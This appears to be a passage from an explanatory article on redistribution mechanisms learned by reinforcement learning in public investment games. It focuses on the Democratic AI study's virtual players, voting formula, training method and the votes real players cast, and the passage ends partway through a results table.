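# Redistribution rules learned by reinforcement learning and judged by human preference

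## What is a redistribution mechanism, and why is it hard to choose a fair one?

A redistribution mechanism is a rule that sets each group member's share of a common fund, based on how much everyone had and gave. Business partners need one to divide a profit, and so does a state that taxes some citizens and pays benefits to others. Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks (mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes automatically) to divide the fund in small economic games, and have paid people to play under the resulting rules.

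The best-known attempt came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a neural network to share out a group's pooled money to win the players' votes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a network to maximise the total earnings of people who share a resource, without voting. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (June 2026) applied the approach to large networks of simulated players.

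A fair redistribution mechanism is hard to choose because people disagree about what a fair division is, and because any division also changes how much people are willing to contribute the next time.

### The public investment game

Most of the evidence on learned redistribution comes from a single game. *HCMD-zero* (2022), a follow-up to the Democratic AI study, calls it the public investment game. Four people play 10 rounds online. Each round, every player receives an endowment of coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The computer multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a mechanism shares it out among the players. All four then see what everyone gave and received.

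Endowments can be unequal. One player, the head player, always receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, receive equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the group. In the 2022 study, chance decided who became the head player, and the endowments stayed the same from round to round. The coins converted into real money at the end.

Player $i$ has an endowment of $e_i$ coins, contributes $c_i$ to the fund and receives a payout $y_i$ from it, ending the round with $e_i - c_i + y_i$ coins. The mechanism sets only the payouts, which must add up to the whole fund.

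Suppose the mechanism splits the fund equally among four players. Each coin a player gives becomes 1.6 coins in the fund, and the player gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4 of a coin. The player loses 0.6 of a coin, while the group gains 0.6. If each player starts with 10 coins, each ends the round with 16 if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. But if one player keeps all 10 coins while the other three give everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12. Economists call this free riding. Keeping a coin earns a player more than giving it, whatever the others do, as long as the growth factor (here 1.6) is smaller than the number of players, but if everybody free-rides, the fund is empty. *The Good Shepherd* (2022), which uses a one-round version of the game and a mechanism that aims for the highest total welfare, notes that under a badly designed mechanism the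 temptation to free-ride keeps players from contributing, and total welfare drops.

Economists have run experiments on the equal split for decades. *The determinants of trust* describes one with almost the same numbers (groups of four, 10 units each, a factor of 1.6) on large representative samples in six OECD countries. People start such games by giving more than a selfish and rational player would, then give less as the game repeats, although giving rarely disappears altogether, according to *The stability of conditional cooperation*. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* examines data in which average contributions fell from 6.53 tokens in the first of 27 periods to 1.64 by the ninth and 1.07 by the last. The median player gave nothing from the third period on, but about a fifth of the participants were still giving something at the end.

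Researchers disagree about why people stop giving. One explanation is that most players will give if others do, and stop when the others disappoint them. Another is that they were mainly self-interested all along and needed a few rounds to learn that giving does not pay. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* takes the second view in its title. The dispute matters to anyone designing a mechanism because disappointed cooperators might welcome a rule that is hard on free riders if they think free riders deserve it, whereas self-interested learners will care only about what the rule pays them.

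One older remedy lets players pay to punish each other. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy across 360 variants of the game with 7,100 participants. Its effect on welfare ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction, depending on the game's set-up. A redistribution mechanism changes the payouts directly, without punishment by the players, but there is no obvious reason for its effects to depend less on the set-up.

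### Three familiar rules

Koster and colleagues used three rules from political philosophy for comparison. If the players contribute a total of $C$, the fund is $1.6\,C$.

The strict egalitarian rule gives each player a quarter of the fund, regardless of what anyone contributed: $y_i = 1.6\,C/4$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* defines strict egalitarianism as the principle that all members of society should receive equal material goods. The rule in the game is milder because it divides only the fund equally. It doesn't redistribute the coins that players keep, so players are tempted to keep them.

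Under the libertarian rule, each player gets back 1.6 times what they gave ($y_i = 1.6\,c_i$). Koster and colleagues trace the rule to the American philosopher Robert Nozick and his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick argued that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract. In *Distributive Justice*, he wrote that "there is no central distribution" and that no person or group has the right to control all the resources and decide how to dole them out. As the course notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) explain, he also rejected every principle that requires holdings to fit a pattern, because people who are free to spend their money as they like will soon break the pattern.

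The libertarian rule is about as close as a mechanism can get to having no distributor. Each player's coins grow and return to their owner, so free riding disappears because no one receives a share of what others put in. But the rule fits Nozick's view only loosely. His defence of unequal holdings depends on how people acquired them, and in the game a player gets 10 coins through a random draw. It is debatable whether that gives anyone the kind of claim he had in mind.

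The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to relative contributions, the fraction of their endowment that each player gives. Player $i$'s relative contribution is $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$, and the payout is $y_i = 1.6\,C \times \rho_i/P$, where $P$ is the sum of all four relative contributions. A tail player who gives 2 coins out of 2 therefore receives the same payout as a head player who gives 10 out of 10. Koster and colleagues take the idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue*, which holds that people should be responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they started with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes the wider family of theories, in which the results of free actions are just except where they depend on morally arbitrary factors. In this game, the arbitrary factor is the endowment. When all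 endowments are equal, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules give identical payouts, because relative contributions are then proportional to the number of coins given.

An example round shows how much the rules can differ. The head player has 10 coins and gives 5. Three tail players, A, B and C, have 2 coins each and give 2, 1 and 0. The four players contribute 8 coins in total, and the fund grows to 12.8.

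| | Head player | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative contribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payout, strict egalitarian rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Payout, libertarian rule | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Payout, liberal egalitarian rule | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The relative contributions add up to 2, so under the liberal egalitarian rule, player A, whose relative contribution is 1, gets half the fund. The head player put in more than half of the money but gets a quarter of the fund.

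Surplus and the Gini coefficient summarise such outcomes. Surplus measures the players' total earnings. Koster and colleagues define it as everything the players end up with divided by their total endowments, so it runs from 1 (nobody gives) to 1.6 (everybody gives everything). Other studies define it slightly differently. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount towards 1 when one person has everything. The endowments 10, 2, 2, 2 have a Gini coefficient of 0.38, which Koster and colleagues compare to present-day Russia. In the worked round, the players keep 8 coins and receive 12.8, so the surplus is 20.8 divided by 16, or 1.3, under every rule. The Gini coefficient of coins kept plus payouts is 0.19 under the strict egalitarian rule, 0.25 under the liberal egalitarian rule and 0.40 under the libertarian rule.

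Players change how much they contribute in response to what they receive, so choosing a rule involves more than deciding how much inequality to accept.

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, when the tail players each give all 2 of their coins, every coin the head player gives makes him or her poorer. A head player who gives nothing gets nothing from the fund and ends the round with 10 coins. If the head player gives 5, the fund is 17.6 and the relative contributions sum to 3.5. The head player's share is then a seventh of the fund, about 2.5 coins, which together with the 5 coins kept makes about 7.5. If the head player gives all 10, the fund grows to 25.6 and a quarter of it comes back, so he or she ends with 6.4. Across these three cases, each tail player's final holding rises from 3.2 coins to about 5 and then to 6.4, and the group's total rises from 19.6 to 25.6.

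The gap in endowments causes this. The head player's ten coins would make up most of the fund, but the head player would be entitled to only a quarter of it. If the tail players had 5 coins each and gave them all, the head player would end up with the same amount by giving everything as by giving nothing. If the tail players had more than 5 coins each, the head player would do better by giving everything.

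*Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes a dilemma in choosing a rule. A more libertarian rule widens inequality, and the less well-off majority dislikes it. A more egalitarian rule gives more of the richest player's money to the others, so that player loses the reason to contribute and the fund can collapse for everybody.

### How contributions moved under each rule

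In Experiment 1, Koster and colleagues tested how real players respond. They put 756 people into groups of four, in which the head player had 10 coins and the tail players had 2, 4 or 10. Each group played several games of 10 rounds, each game under a different redistribution rule. The players got detailed instructions about the game but no explanation of these rules, which they had to learn from experience.

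At all three levels of tail endowment, head players' contributions fell over the rounds under the strict egalitarian rule, as earlier public goods experiments would suggest, and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat, which limited the money available to share.

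A more informative comparison is between head players who all had 10 coins but whose companions were richer or poorer. Under the strict egalitarian rule, the companions' endowments made no detectable difference to what the head player gave (P = 0.745). Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gave less when the others were poorer (P < 0.001), as expected from the arithmetic above if the player notices where the coins go. This effect was moderate, accounting for about 7% of the variation. Under the libertarian rule, the effect in the published paper falls short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.069), although Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had reported a clear effect in the preprint of the same study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Because of this discrepancy, the claim that inequality reduces contributions is safest for the liberal egalitarian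 rule.

The strict egalitarian data come from a practice game that every group played first, so differences between that rule and the others could partly reflect inexperience. Koster and colleagues report a nearly identical pattern in their second experiment, where they varied the order of the rules, which makes inexperience a less likely explanation. They reported no votes from Experiment 1, so it provides evidence about how each rule affects contributions but not about which rule people prefer.

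Koster and colleagues list several ways a redistribution rule can fail. Free riding can cause a general collapse in contributions, outcomes can be too unequal, or the rule can be so hard on the wealthiest player that he or she stops contributing to the fund. Fixing one of these problems tends to cause another.

### Why learn a rule instead of deriving it

Economists call the study of such problems mechanism design. They look for rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce an outcome the designer wants. Sometimes they can derive the best rule mathematically. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a rational bidder provably does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Such proofs are hard to find for even slightly more complex problems. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the design of an optimal auction for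 just two bidders and two items is still only partly solved.

Choosing a rule for real people is also hard because deriving the best one requires a model of how players will react. The usual model is a rational player who maximises earnings, but actual players use rules of thumb, mind losses more than gains, and may favour even splits when contributions were uneven. A rule that is optimal in theory may therefore do badly in practice. Ordinary experiments are of limited help because researchers can test people on only a few of the endless ways to turn four endowments and four contributions into four payouts.

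Reinforcement learning replaces the proof with trial and error. A program takes actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. In the Democratic AI study, the program is a neural network that takes in the endowments and contributions of all four players each round and outputs four shares that add up to one. The computer plays many simulated games and, after each batch, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise the reward. The reward is the number of votes from virtual players, which are also networks and imitate how people play. Nobody has to write the rule beforehand, and the search can find rules that no philosopher has proposed.

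Somebody still has to choose the reward, though, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about that choice. The AI Economist, an earlier system that Tacchetti and colleagues review, set taxes for simulated workers, and its designers rewarded it for productivity multiplied by equality. The target for the mechanism in *The Good Shepherd* was the players' average earnings. In both cases, researchers decided in advance what a good society looks like. Koster and colleagues hoped to leave that judgement to voters.

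A network may also learn a rule that works but that nobody can explain. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* addresses this by distilling the trained network into simpler rules that a person can read.

### What "matching fairness preferences" could mean

The claim that a network's learned rule matches people's preferences about fairness might mean that the rule wins votes. In the 2022 study, players tried two mechanisms, voted for one, and then played extra rounds for money. Each mechanism's chance of being used in those rounds equaled its share of the group's votes. The vote therefore had consequences, which makes it better evidence than an opinion given with nothing at stake. But people can vote from any motive, and both egalitarian rules can win even if no voter cares about equality. If each player in the worked round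 votes for the larger payout, the liberal egalitarian rule beats the libertarian rule by two votes to one, because A and B gain from it, the head player loses, and C gets nothing either way. The strict egalitarian rule also beats the libertarian rule by two to one, with the votes of B and C, even though C contributed nothing.

The claim might instead mean that people rate the rule as fair. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, after the vote players answered seven questions about the two mechanisms, which the game called referees, including "Which referee will be fairer?" That question is explicitly about fairness, but players had nothing at stake in answering it, and having just made more money under one referee than the other may bias even a sincere answer. Tacchetti and colleagues caution that the preferences people report do not always match the ones their behaviour reveals.

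The most demanding reading is that the rule agrees with the judgement of an impartial spectator, someone who decides how others' money is divided and gains nothing from the decision. In a 2007 experiment, *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had players produce money, through an investment they chose and a rate of return they did not, and then decide how to divide it. The researchers estimated how common strict egalitarian, liberal egalitarian and libertarian ideals were among the players, and separately how much weight players gave to fairness against their own gain. These players had money at stake, so they were not spectators, but the method separates what a person thinks is fair from how far the person acts on it, which a vote count alone does not. If people hold several ideals, as the title suggests, even a panel of impartial judges might not agree on a single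 rule.

Koster and colleagues did at one point ask people to divide other players' money. But they paid these people £2 for every vote they won, which gave them a stake in pleasing voters, so they were not disinterested spectators. The researchers also used votes to train the network.

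## How is a mechanism trained to win people's votes?

In the 2022 Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues trained a network called the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM). They recorded people playing the public investment game, trained virtual players on these records, and then trained HCRM in simulated games to win the virtual players' votes. After that, they tested HCRM on new people, added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

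The researchers trained HCRM with simulated players because real ones are slow and expensive. A session with four people took 20 to 30 minutes, and the final training run needed about 10 million games. HCRM could therefore learn only what wins the simulated players' votes, so its success with real people depends heavily on how closely the simulated ones give and vote like them.

### Virtual players

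The training data came from pilot experiments. In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues report 4,809 games of 10 rounds that people played under various mechanisms, including earlier versions of HCRM. The endowments matched those in the later experiments only loosely. In 966 games all players had the same endowment, and in 648 the tail players had 2 or 4 coins each. The rest used sets such as 10, 5, 4 and 3 coins, or random endowments.

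Players also dropped out more often than the main text of the paper suggests. It mentions "a handful" of pilot games with dropouts, but according to the supplement, only 2,491 of the 4,809 games had all four players to the end. In the other 48%, a program that contributed at random replaced at least one player. The researchers left the program's moves out of the training, but the remaining players in those games were still reacting to random contributions.

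A virtual player is a network that predicts how many coins one person will contribute next. After each round it receives the endowment, contribution, relative contribution and payout of each of the four players, 16 numbers in all. These pass through a layer of 64 units and then through a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. The LSTM carries an internal state from one round to the next, so the prediction for round 7 can depend on what happened in round 2. The output is a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins, and the program rules out any amount larger than the player's endowment. In a simulated game, the computer draws the contribution at random from these probabilities.

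The network predicts probabilities because people in the same position do different things. In the first round, most head players gave nothing, half or all of their 10 coins. A network that predicted a single average would predict about 5 for all of them. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), the preprint of the later study on sharing a common resource, attributes the same design to the noise in human behaviour.

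The network is trained to give the highest possible probability to the contributions people actually chose. The loss for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If $p$ was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training adjusted the network 30,000 times to reduce the average loss, with two small penalty terms to stop it from fitting the training games too closely. This took less than six hours on ordinary processors. The network reproduces any free riding, generosity or confusion in the data without modelling why people give.

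Koster and colleagues tested the virtual players against the contributions of 384 people whose games they had kept out of the training data. These people played under conditions close to those of the final experiments, including two levels of tail endowment (6 and 8 coins) that the training games lacked. In the preprint, plots of human and virtual contributions under four mechanisms look much alike. However, the researchers also chose the network's size and learning rate by picking the settings that gave the smallest error on these same 384 people. The test therefore makes the virtual players look somewhat more accurate than a test on people not used to choose the settings would.

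### How virtual players vote

The virtual players learned from data how to contribute, but the researchers wrote their voting rule by hand. In pilot games, relative payout (a player's payout divided by their endowment) had been the best predictor of votes, so the researchers made it the only factor in the virtual players' votes.

Let $R_A$ be the sum of a player's relative payouts over the 10 rounds under mechanism A, and $R_B$ the same sum under mechanism B. The chance that the player votes for A is a logistic function of the difference, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers set its slope to 1.4, which in the usual notation means

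$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

With no difference, the chance is 50%. With a difference of 0.5 it is about 67%, and with a difference of 1 about 80%. These differences are small over a whole game, since a player reaches 1 by receiving an extra tenth of their endowment each round. An extra half of the endowment each round makes the vote practically certain.

Because payouts are divided by endowments, a coin changes some players' votes more than others. Suppose a group has endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and everybody is undecided. Giving a tail player one extra coin over the whole game raises that player's relative payout by 0.5 and the chance of their vote from 50% to 67%. Taking the coin from the head player lowers that player's relative payout by only 0.1 and the chance of their vote from 50% to about 47%. The formula therefore rewards moving money from the head player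 to the tail players, regardless of how many tail players there are. This effect disappears when all endowments are equal.

The formula also leaves out the coins that a player keeps. Suppose that under mechanism A the head player contributes nothing, receives nothing and ends the game with 100 coins. Under mechanism B, the same player contributes everything, gets 6.4 coins back each round and ends with 64. The relative payouts sum to 0 under A and 6.4 under B, so the formula makes a vote for B nearly certain. A mechanism can therefore gain simulated votes by getting players to contribute, even when they end up with fewer coins. Whether real voters would vote the same way depends on their motives.

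### An opponent to train against

A vote compares two mechanisms, so the researchers needed an opponent for HCRM. They wanted the strongest simple rule they could find, so they built a family of rules to search, with two adjustable numbers, $v$ and $w$, each between 0 and 1.

The number $w$ sets how much a player's payout depends on his or her own contribution as opposed to the average of the other three. The number $v$ sets whether contributions count as a fraction of the endowment or in coins. The symbols are the same as before, and $\bar{c}_{-i}$ and $\bar{\rho}_{-i}$ are the averages of the other three players' contributions and relative contributions. The payout is

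$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}} + (1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}},$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}} = 1.6\,[\,w\,c_i + (1-w)\,\bar{c}_{-i}\,],$$

$$y_i^{\text{rel}} = 1.6\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w\,\rho_i + (1-w)\,\bar{\rho}_{-i}\,].$$

The factor $C/P$ turns relative contributions back into coins, so that the payouts add up to the whole fund for any $v$ and $w$.

This family includes all three familiar rules. With $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, only the player's own coins count and $y_i = 1.6\,c_i$, which is the libertarian rule. With $w = 1$ and $v = 1$, the payout is $1.6\,C\,\rho_i/P$, which is the liberal egalitarian rule. With $w = 1/4$, the player's own contribution gets a weight of 1/4 and the average of the other three gets 3/4, so all four contributions count equally and $y_i = 1.6\,C/4$, which is the strict egalitarian rule. The value of $v$ makes no difference when $w = 1/4$ or when all endowments are equal.

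Other settings give mixtures, some of them odd. In the earlier example round, the head player gives 5 of 10 coins, and A, B and C, with 2 coins each, give 2, 1 and 0. The rule halfway between libertarian and liberal egalitarian ($w = 1$, $v = 1/2$) pays them 5.6, 4.8, 2.4 and 0 coins. With $w = 0$ and $v = 0$, a player's payout depends only on what the others gave. The payouts are then about 1.6, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.3, so player C gets the most despite contributing nothing.

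Koster and colleagues played rules from this family against each other in a simulated tournament. Virtual players played under both rules of each pair and then voted by the formula, and the researchers estimated each rule's votes from 4,096 simulated games. The preprint reports the results for nine rules, which combine the values 0, ½ and 1 for $v$ and $w$. The liberal egalitarian rule came out on top, with these vote shares against each of the nine:

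| Opponent | $v = 0$ (coins) | $v = ½$ | $v = 1$ (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ (others' contributions only) | 65.3% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| $w = ½$ | 57.6% | 57.5% | 57.9% |
| $w = 1$ (own contribution only) | 53.3% (libertarian) | 50.6% | 50.0% (itself) |

A tournament of this kind can fail to produce a clear winner, because rule X may beat Y, Y may beat Z, and Z may beat X. The researchers found no such loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. They describe the liberal egalitarian rule as the tournament's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two designers each had to pick a rule from the family to win votes, both would pick this one and neither could gain by switching.

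Most of the liberal egalitarian rule's advantage comes from $w$, because virtual players strongly prefer rules that pay them for their own contributions. The choice between counting coins and counting fractions matters much less, and the rule beats the halfway rule by a very small margin. The result also depends on the voting formula. Virtual voters judge their payout relative to their endowment, and the winning rule measures contributions the same way. A formula based on coins might have led to a different opponent. The family has no rule with a threshold, such as one that pays nothing to players who give less than a certain fraction, so the tournament could not test whether voters would like one.

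### The network that divides the fund

In each round, HCRM receives 12 numbers (the endowment, contribution and relative contribution of each of the four players) and outputs four shares. The network could in principle compute the relative contributions from the other eight numbers, but giving it these ratios directly makes liberal egalitarian rules easier to learn.

A player's share doesn't depend on the order in which the players are listed. The researchers used a graph network for this, which represents each player as a point connected to all the others. For every pair of players, one function combines the two players' numbers. The network adds up the results from each player's incoming connections, and a second function combines this sum with the player's own numbers. Because the same two functions are used for all pairs and all players, swapping two players in the input swaps their shares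 in the output. HCRM has two such stages in a row, and the second gives each player a single score $z_i$. This design prevents a rule such as "never pay player 2", but HCRM can still treat the head player differently because the endowments are among the inputs.

A softmax function turns the scores into shares:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3} + e^{z_4}}.$$

If one player has a score of 1 and the other three have 0, the first player's share is about 48% and the others get about 17% each. Shares are always positive, so HCRM can cut a player's payout to almost nothing but not to zero.

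Unlike the virtual players, HCRM has no memory of earlier rounds, so a player who gives everything in round 10 after nine rounds of giving nothing gets the same treatment as one who gave everything all along. Koster and colleagues imposed this limit deliberately. It let them draw the whole rule as a surface that shows the head player's share for each combination of contributions. It also prevented the network from tracking an individual's history, which they consider a privacy benefit. However, HCRM can't use warnings, forgiveness or any other policy that depends on a player's record.

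### Learning from simulated votes

HCRM's score for a simulated game, $J$, is the expected number of votes for HCRM over the liberal egalitarian rule, found by adding the four players' chances of voting for it. The score ranges from 0 to 4, and 2 is a tie. It doesn't take into account which rule wins the election, so raising a fourth player's chance from 10% to 30% adds as much to the score as raising the deciding voter's from 40% to 60%.

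Training consisted of 10,000 updates. For each update, the computer simulated two batches of 512 games, one under HCRM and one under the rival, and paired games across the batches, which gave 2,048 votes. The tail players had one of eight endowments between 2 and 10 coins. The computer then calculated the gradient, which is the direction to shift HCRM's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average $J$, and shifted them slightly in that direction.

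The parameters affect the votes in two ways. First, they directly change how the fund is shared, which changes the payouts and therefore the votes. Each of these steps is smooth, so a computer can differentiate it automatically. Second, payouts in one round change what the virtual players give in later rounds, which changes the size of the fund. Automatic differentiation doesn't work for this second effect, because the computer draws each contribution at random as a whole number of coins. A tiny change in a payout changes the probability of drawing 3 coins, but it can't change the draw to 3.01.

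Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, showed how to deal with calculations that mix smooth steps and random draws. If $p_\theta(c)$ is the probability of a series of contributions $c$, the average score is $\sum_c p_\theta(c)\,J_\theta(c)$. Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since the derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, the result is again an average over simulated games:

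$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + J\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(c)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

The computer can estimate this by playing many games and averaging. In practice, Koster and colleagues gave it a single expression to differentiate, the surrogate objective:

$$S = J + \bot(J) \times \sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10} \log p\big(\bot(c_i^t)\big).$$

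- The first $J$ covers the direct way. Differentiating it shows how the votes would change if the shares changed and everyone contributed the same as before.
- The symbol $\bot$ means "treat this as a constant when differentiating". In $\bot(J)$, the score serves only as a weight.
- $\log p(\bot(c_i^t))$ is the logarithm of the probability that virtual player $i$ would contribute what it did contribute in round $t$. The number of coins is a constant, but its probability depends on the payouts of earlier rounds and so on HCRM's parameters.
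- The sum starts at round 2 because players make their first contribution before HCRM has paid anyone.

The second part of $S$ makes the contributions from high-scoring games more likely relative to those from low-scoring games. HCRM learns about incentives only through this part. Without it, HCRM would treat contributions as fixed and learn only how to divide the existing fund to win the most votes. In unequal groups, that would push it to take from the head player and pay the tail players, since their votes take less money to win, and it would not learn that the head player will then stop contributing.

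To make the estimate less noisy, the researchers subtracted the batch average from $J$. Without this step, if most games score around 2, the second part gives every game a positive weight, good or bad, and the useful signal is the small difference between large numbers. With it, a game that scores 2.3 in a batch averaging 2 gets a weight of 0.3, and one that scores 1.7 gets −0.3. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient correct on average, and Schulman and colleagues note that it usually reduces the noise considerably. They also note that estimates from differentiating through smooth steps tend to be less noisy than those based on probabilities, which is a reason to use the second method only for the contributions.

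Unlike ordinary trial and error, this procedure requires knowing the exact probabilities with which players choose their contributions, and how those probabilities change with payouts. The computer can look these up for virtual players, but nobody knows them for real people, so this method can't train on live players, even with an unlimited budget.

### Back to real people

After 10,000 updates, the researchers froze the network and tested it on new participants. Players learned at the end of the practice game that they would vote. Each group then played 10 rounds under HCRM and 10 under a rival, in an order that varied between groups. HCRM won more votes than each of the three familiar rules, although its margin over the liberal egalitarian rule was small.

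The screen presented the mechanism's decision as a change to an equal split. Players saw the "original project earnings", which were the same for everyone, next to their earnings after the mechanism's adjustment. This might make equality look like the default and any other split look like interference. The researchers ran extra controls in which groups also played under the libertarian rule after the practice game. They report that players still preferred HCRM in every condition they checked, but they don't give the figures.

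While HCRM learns, it tries out rules that no human player has experienced, so the virtual players' behavior under those rules is a guess at how people would respond. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the approach, because a good mechanism requires good models of people, which in turn require data from people who have played under that mechanism. Networks trained by imitation can also predict quite poorly outside the conditions they learned from. In the *HCMD-zero* experiments, models of the players became less accurate as the mechanism moved away from the one they were trained on. Repeating the training loop helps because people play new games under each version of the mechanism, and those games provide data for training the next. The pilot data for HCRM included games played under its predecessors, so its virtual players were trained on at least some games with similar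 rules.

The 2025 study by Koster and colleagues on a shared resource used the same two-stage training, first of imitation players and then of a mechanism. Its simulation needed no theory of how people vote because the computer can add up the players' total earnings.

### How good is the voting formula?

Players only partly determined what HCRM was trained to maximize. Its reward during training came from a formula that the researchers chose after looking at pilot votes, and included no real votes. The formula predicts votes from relative payout. If real people vote on something else, HCRM was trained toward the wrong objective. Koster and colleagues report that HCRM learned similar rules for a wide range of slopes in this formula, so the exact value used, 1.4, is not critical. But the slope only sets how sharply predicted votes respond to relative payout, so varying it doesn't test whether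 relative payout is the right quantity.

The votes from the later experiments offer such a test. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues used them to fit a statistical model with three possible influences: relative payout, payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. Only relative payout reliably predicted votes between HCRM and each of its four rivals (the three familiar rules and a mechanism that the researchers had trained with simulated selfish players). This supports the formula. The preprint describes relative payout as the strongest predictor in all four comparisons, but the support is weaker than that. Against the libertarian rule, the $t$ statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, was 2.45 for relative payout and 3.72 for payout in coins. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the figures were 4.15 and 5.31. The two measures are hard to separate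 because a player who gets more coins also gets more relative to the endowment. Still, payout in coins seems to matter too, at least against these two rivals. If so, the formula underestimated how many coins it takes to win a poorer player's vote. In both comparisons, votes also favoured HCRM for reasons that the three influences didn't capture.

Anyone can try a different formula. DeepMind's *hcmd dai*, a public code package, includes a notebook that loads the study's human data.

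The simulation correctly predicted that HCRM's win in the real elections would be largest against the strict egalitarian rule and smallest against the liberal egalitarian rule, but it did badly at predicting how votes would vary with inequality. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, virtual players gave HCRM between 51.0% and 51.9% of their votes at every level of tail endowment. Among real players, its share ranged from 43.5% when the tail players had 2 coins to 64.5% when everyone had 10. Some of that spread is chance, but the simulation predicted almost no variation, so it is missing something about how people contribute, how they vote, or both.

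## Did people prefer the learned mechanism, and what rule had it learned?

In the 2022 study, new players preferred HCRM to each of the three familiar rules, giving it about 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Most of its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from groups in which everyone had the same endowment. The two rules are also similar. HCRM pays players broadly according to the fraction of their endowment that they give, but very little if they give less than about half.

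### The election

A session had 34 rounds. After the 10 practice rounds, each group played 10 rounds under one mechanism and 10 under another. The researchers balanced the order so that HCRM came first about as often as second. On screen, the mechanisms were labelled referee A and referee B, each with its own colour and symbol. According to a summary by Koster and colleagues on DeepMind's website, players were told only that one referee made the decisions in the first 10 rounds and that another then took over. They didn't know that one referee was a trained network.

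Each player then voted for A or B, and the group played four more rounds under a mechanism chosen by a lottery weighted by the votes. If three of the four players voted for A, the group had a 75% chance of getting A.

Under plain majority rule, a player whose three companions all favour A can't change the outcome, but in the lottery that player's vote for B still gives B a 25% chance. Every vote shifts the probability by 25 percentage points whatever the others do, so nobody gains by voting for the mechanism they like less. Koster and colleagues give this as a merit of the design. With only two options, honest voting is also the best course under majority rule, but the lottery gives even a player who expects to be in the minority a reason to choose carefully.

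Players have only a small financial incentive to vote for the mechanism that pays them more. Suppose a player earns 2 coins more per round under A than under B. Voting for A raises the chance of earning those extra coins in each of four rounds by 25 percentage points, so the vote is worth 2 coins on average. The whole session lasted 34 rounds and paid at most £8.

Koster and colleagues call these elections majoritarian, but they report HCRM's share of individual votes across all groups, so a 60% vote share doesn't mean that HCRM won a majority in 60% of the groups.

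### HCRM against the three familiar rules

In Experiment 2, each group played under HCRM and one of the familiar rules. The researchers recruited more than twice as many players for the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule, because it had been the strongest rival in their simulations and a close contest takes more votes to settle. They set the target numbers beforehand, so they could not stop collecting votes when the result looked good. The liberal egalitarian rule was also the hand-picked opponent in HCRM's training, whereas *HCMD-zero* later trained without a hand-picked opponent.

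In the supplement to the preprint, Koster and colleagues break down the votes by endowment. The head player always had 10 coins, and each entry shows the votes HCRM won out of the total in that contest.

| Each tail player's endowment | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins | 84 of 148 (56.8%) | 92 of 148 (62.2%) | 162 of 372 (43.5%) |
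| 4 coins | 121 of 172 (70.3%) | 96 of 144 (66.7%) | 172 of 332 (51.8%) |
| 6 coins | 93 of 148 (62.8%) | 91 of 156 (58.3%) | 191 of 328 (58.2%) |
| 8 coins | 99 of 144 (68.8%) | 92 of 160 (57.5%) | 186 of 364 (51.1%) |
| 10 coins | 116 of 164 (70.7%) | 79 of 132 (59.8%) | 240 of 372 (64.5%) |
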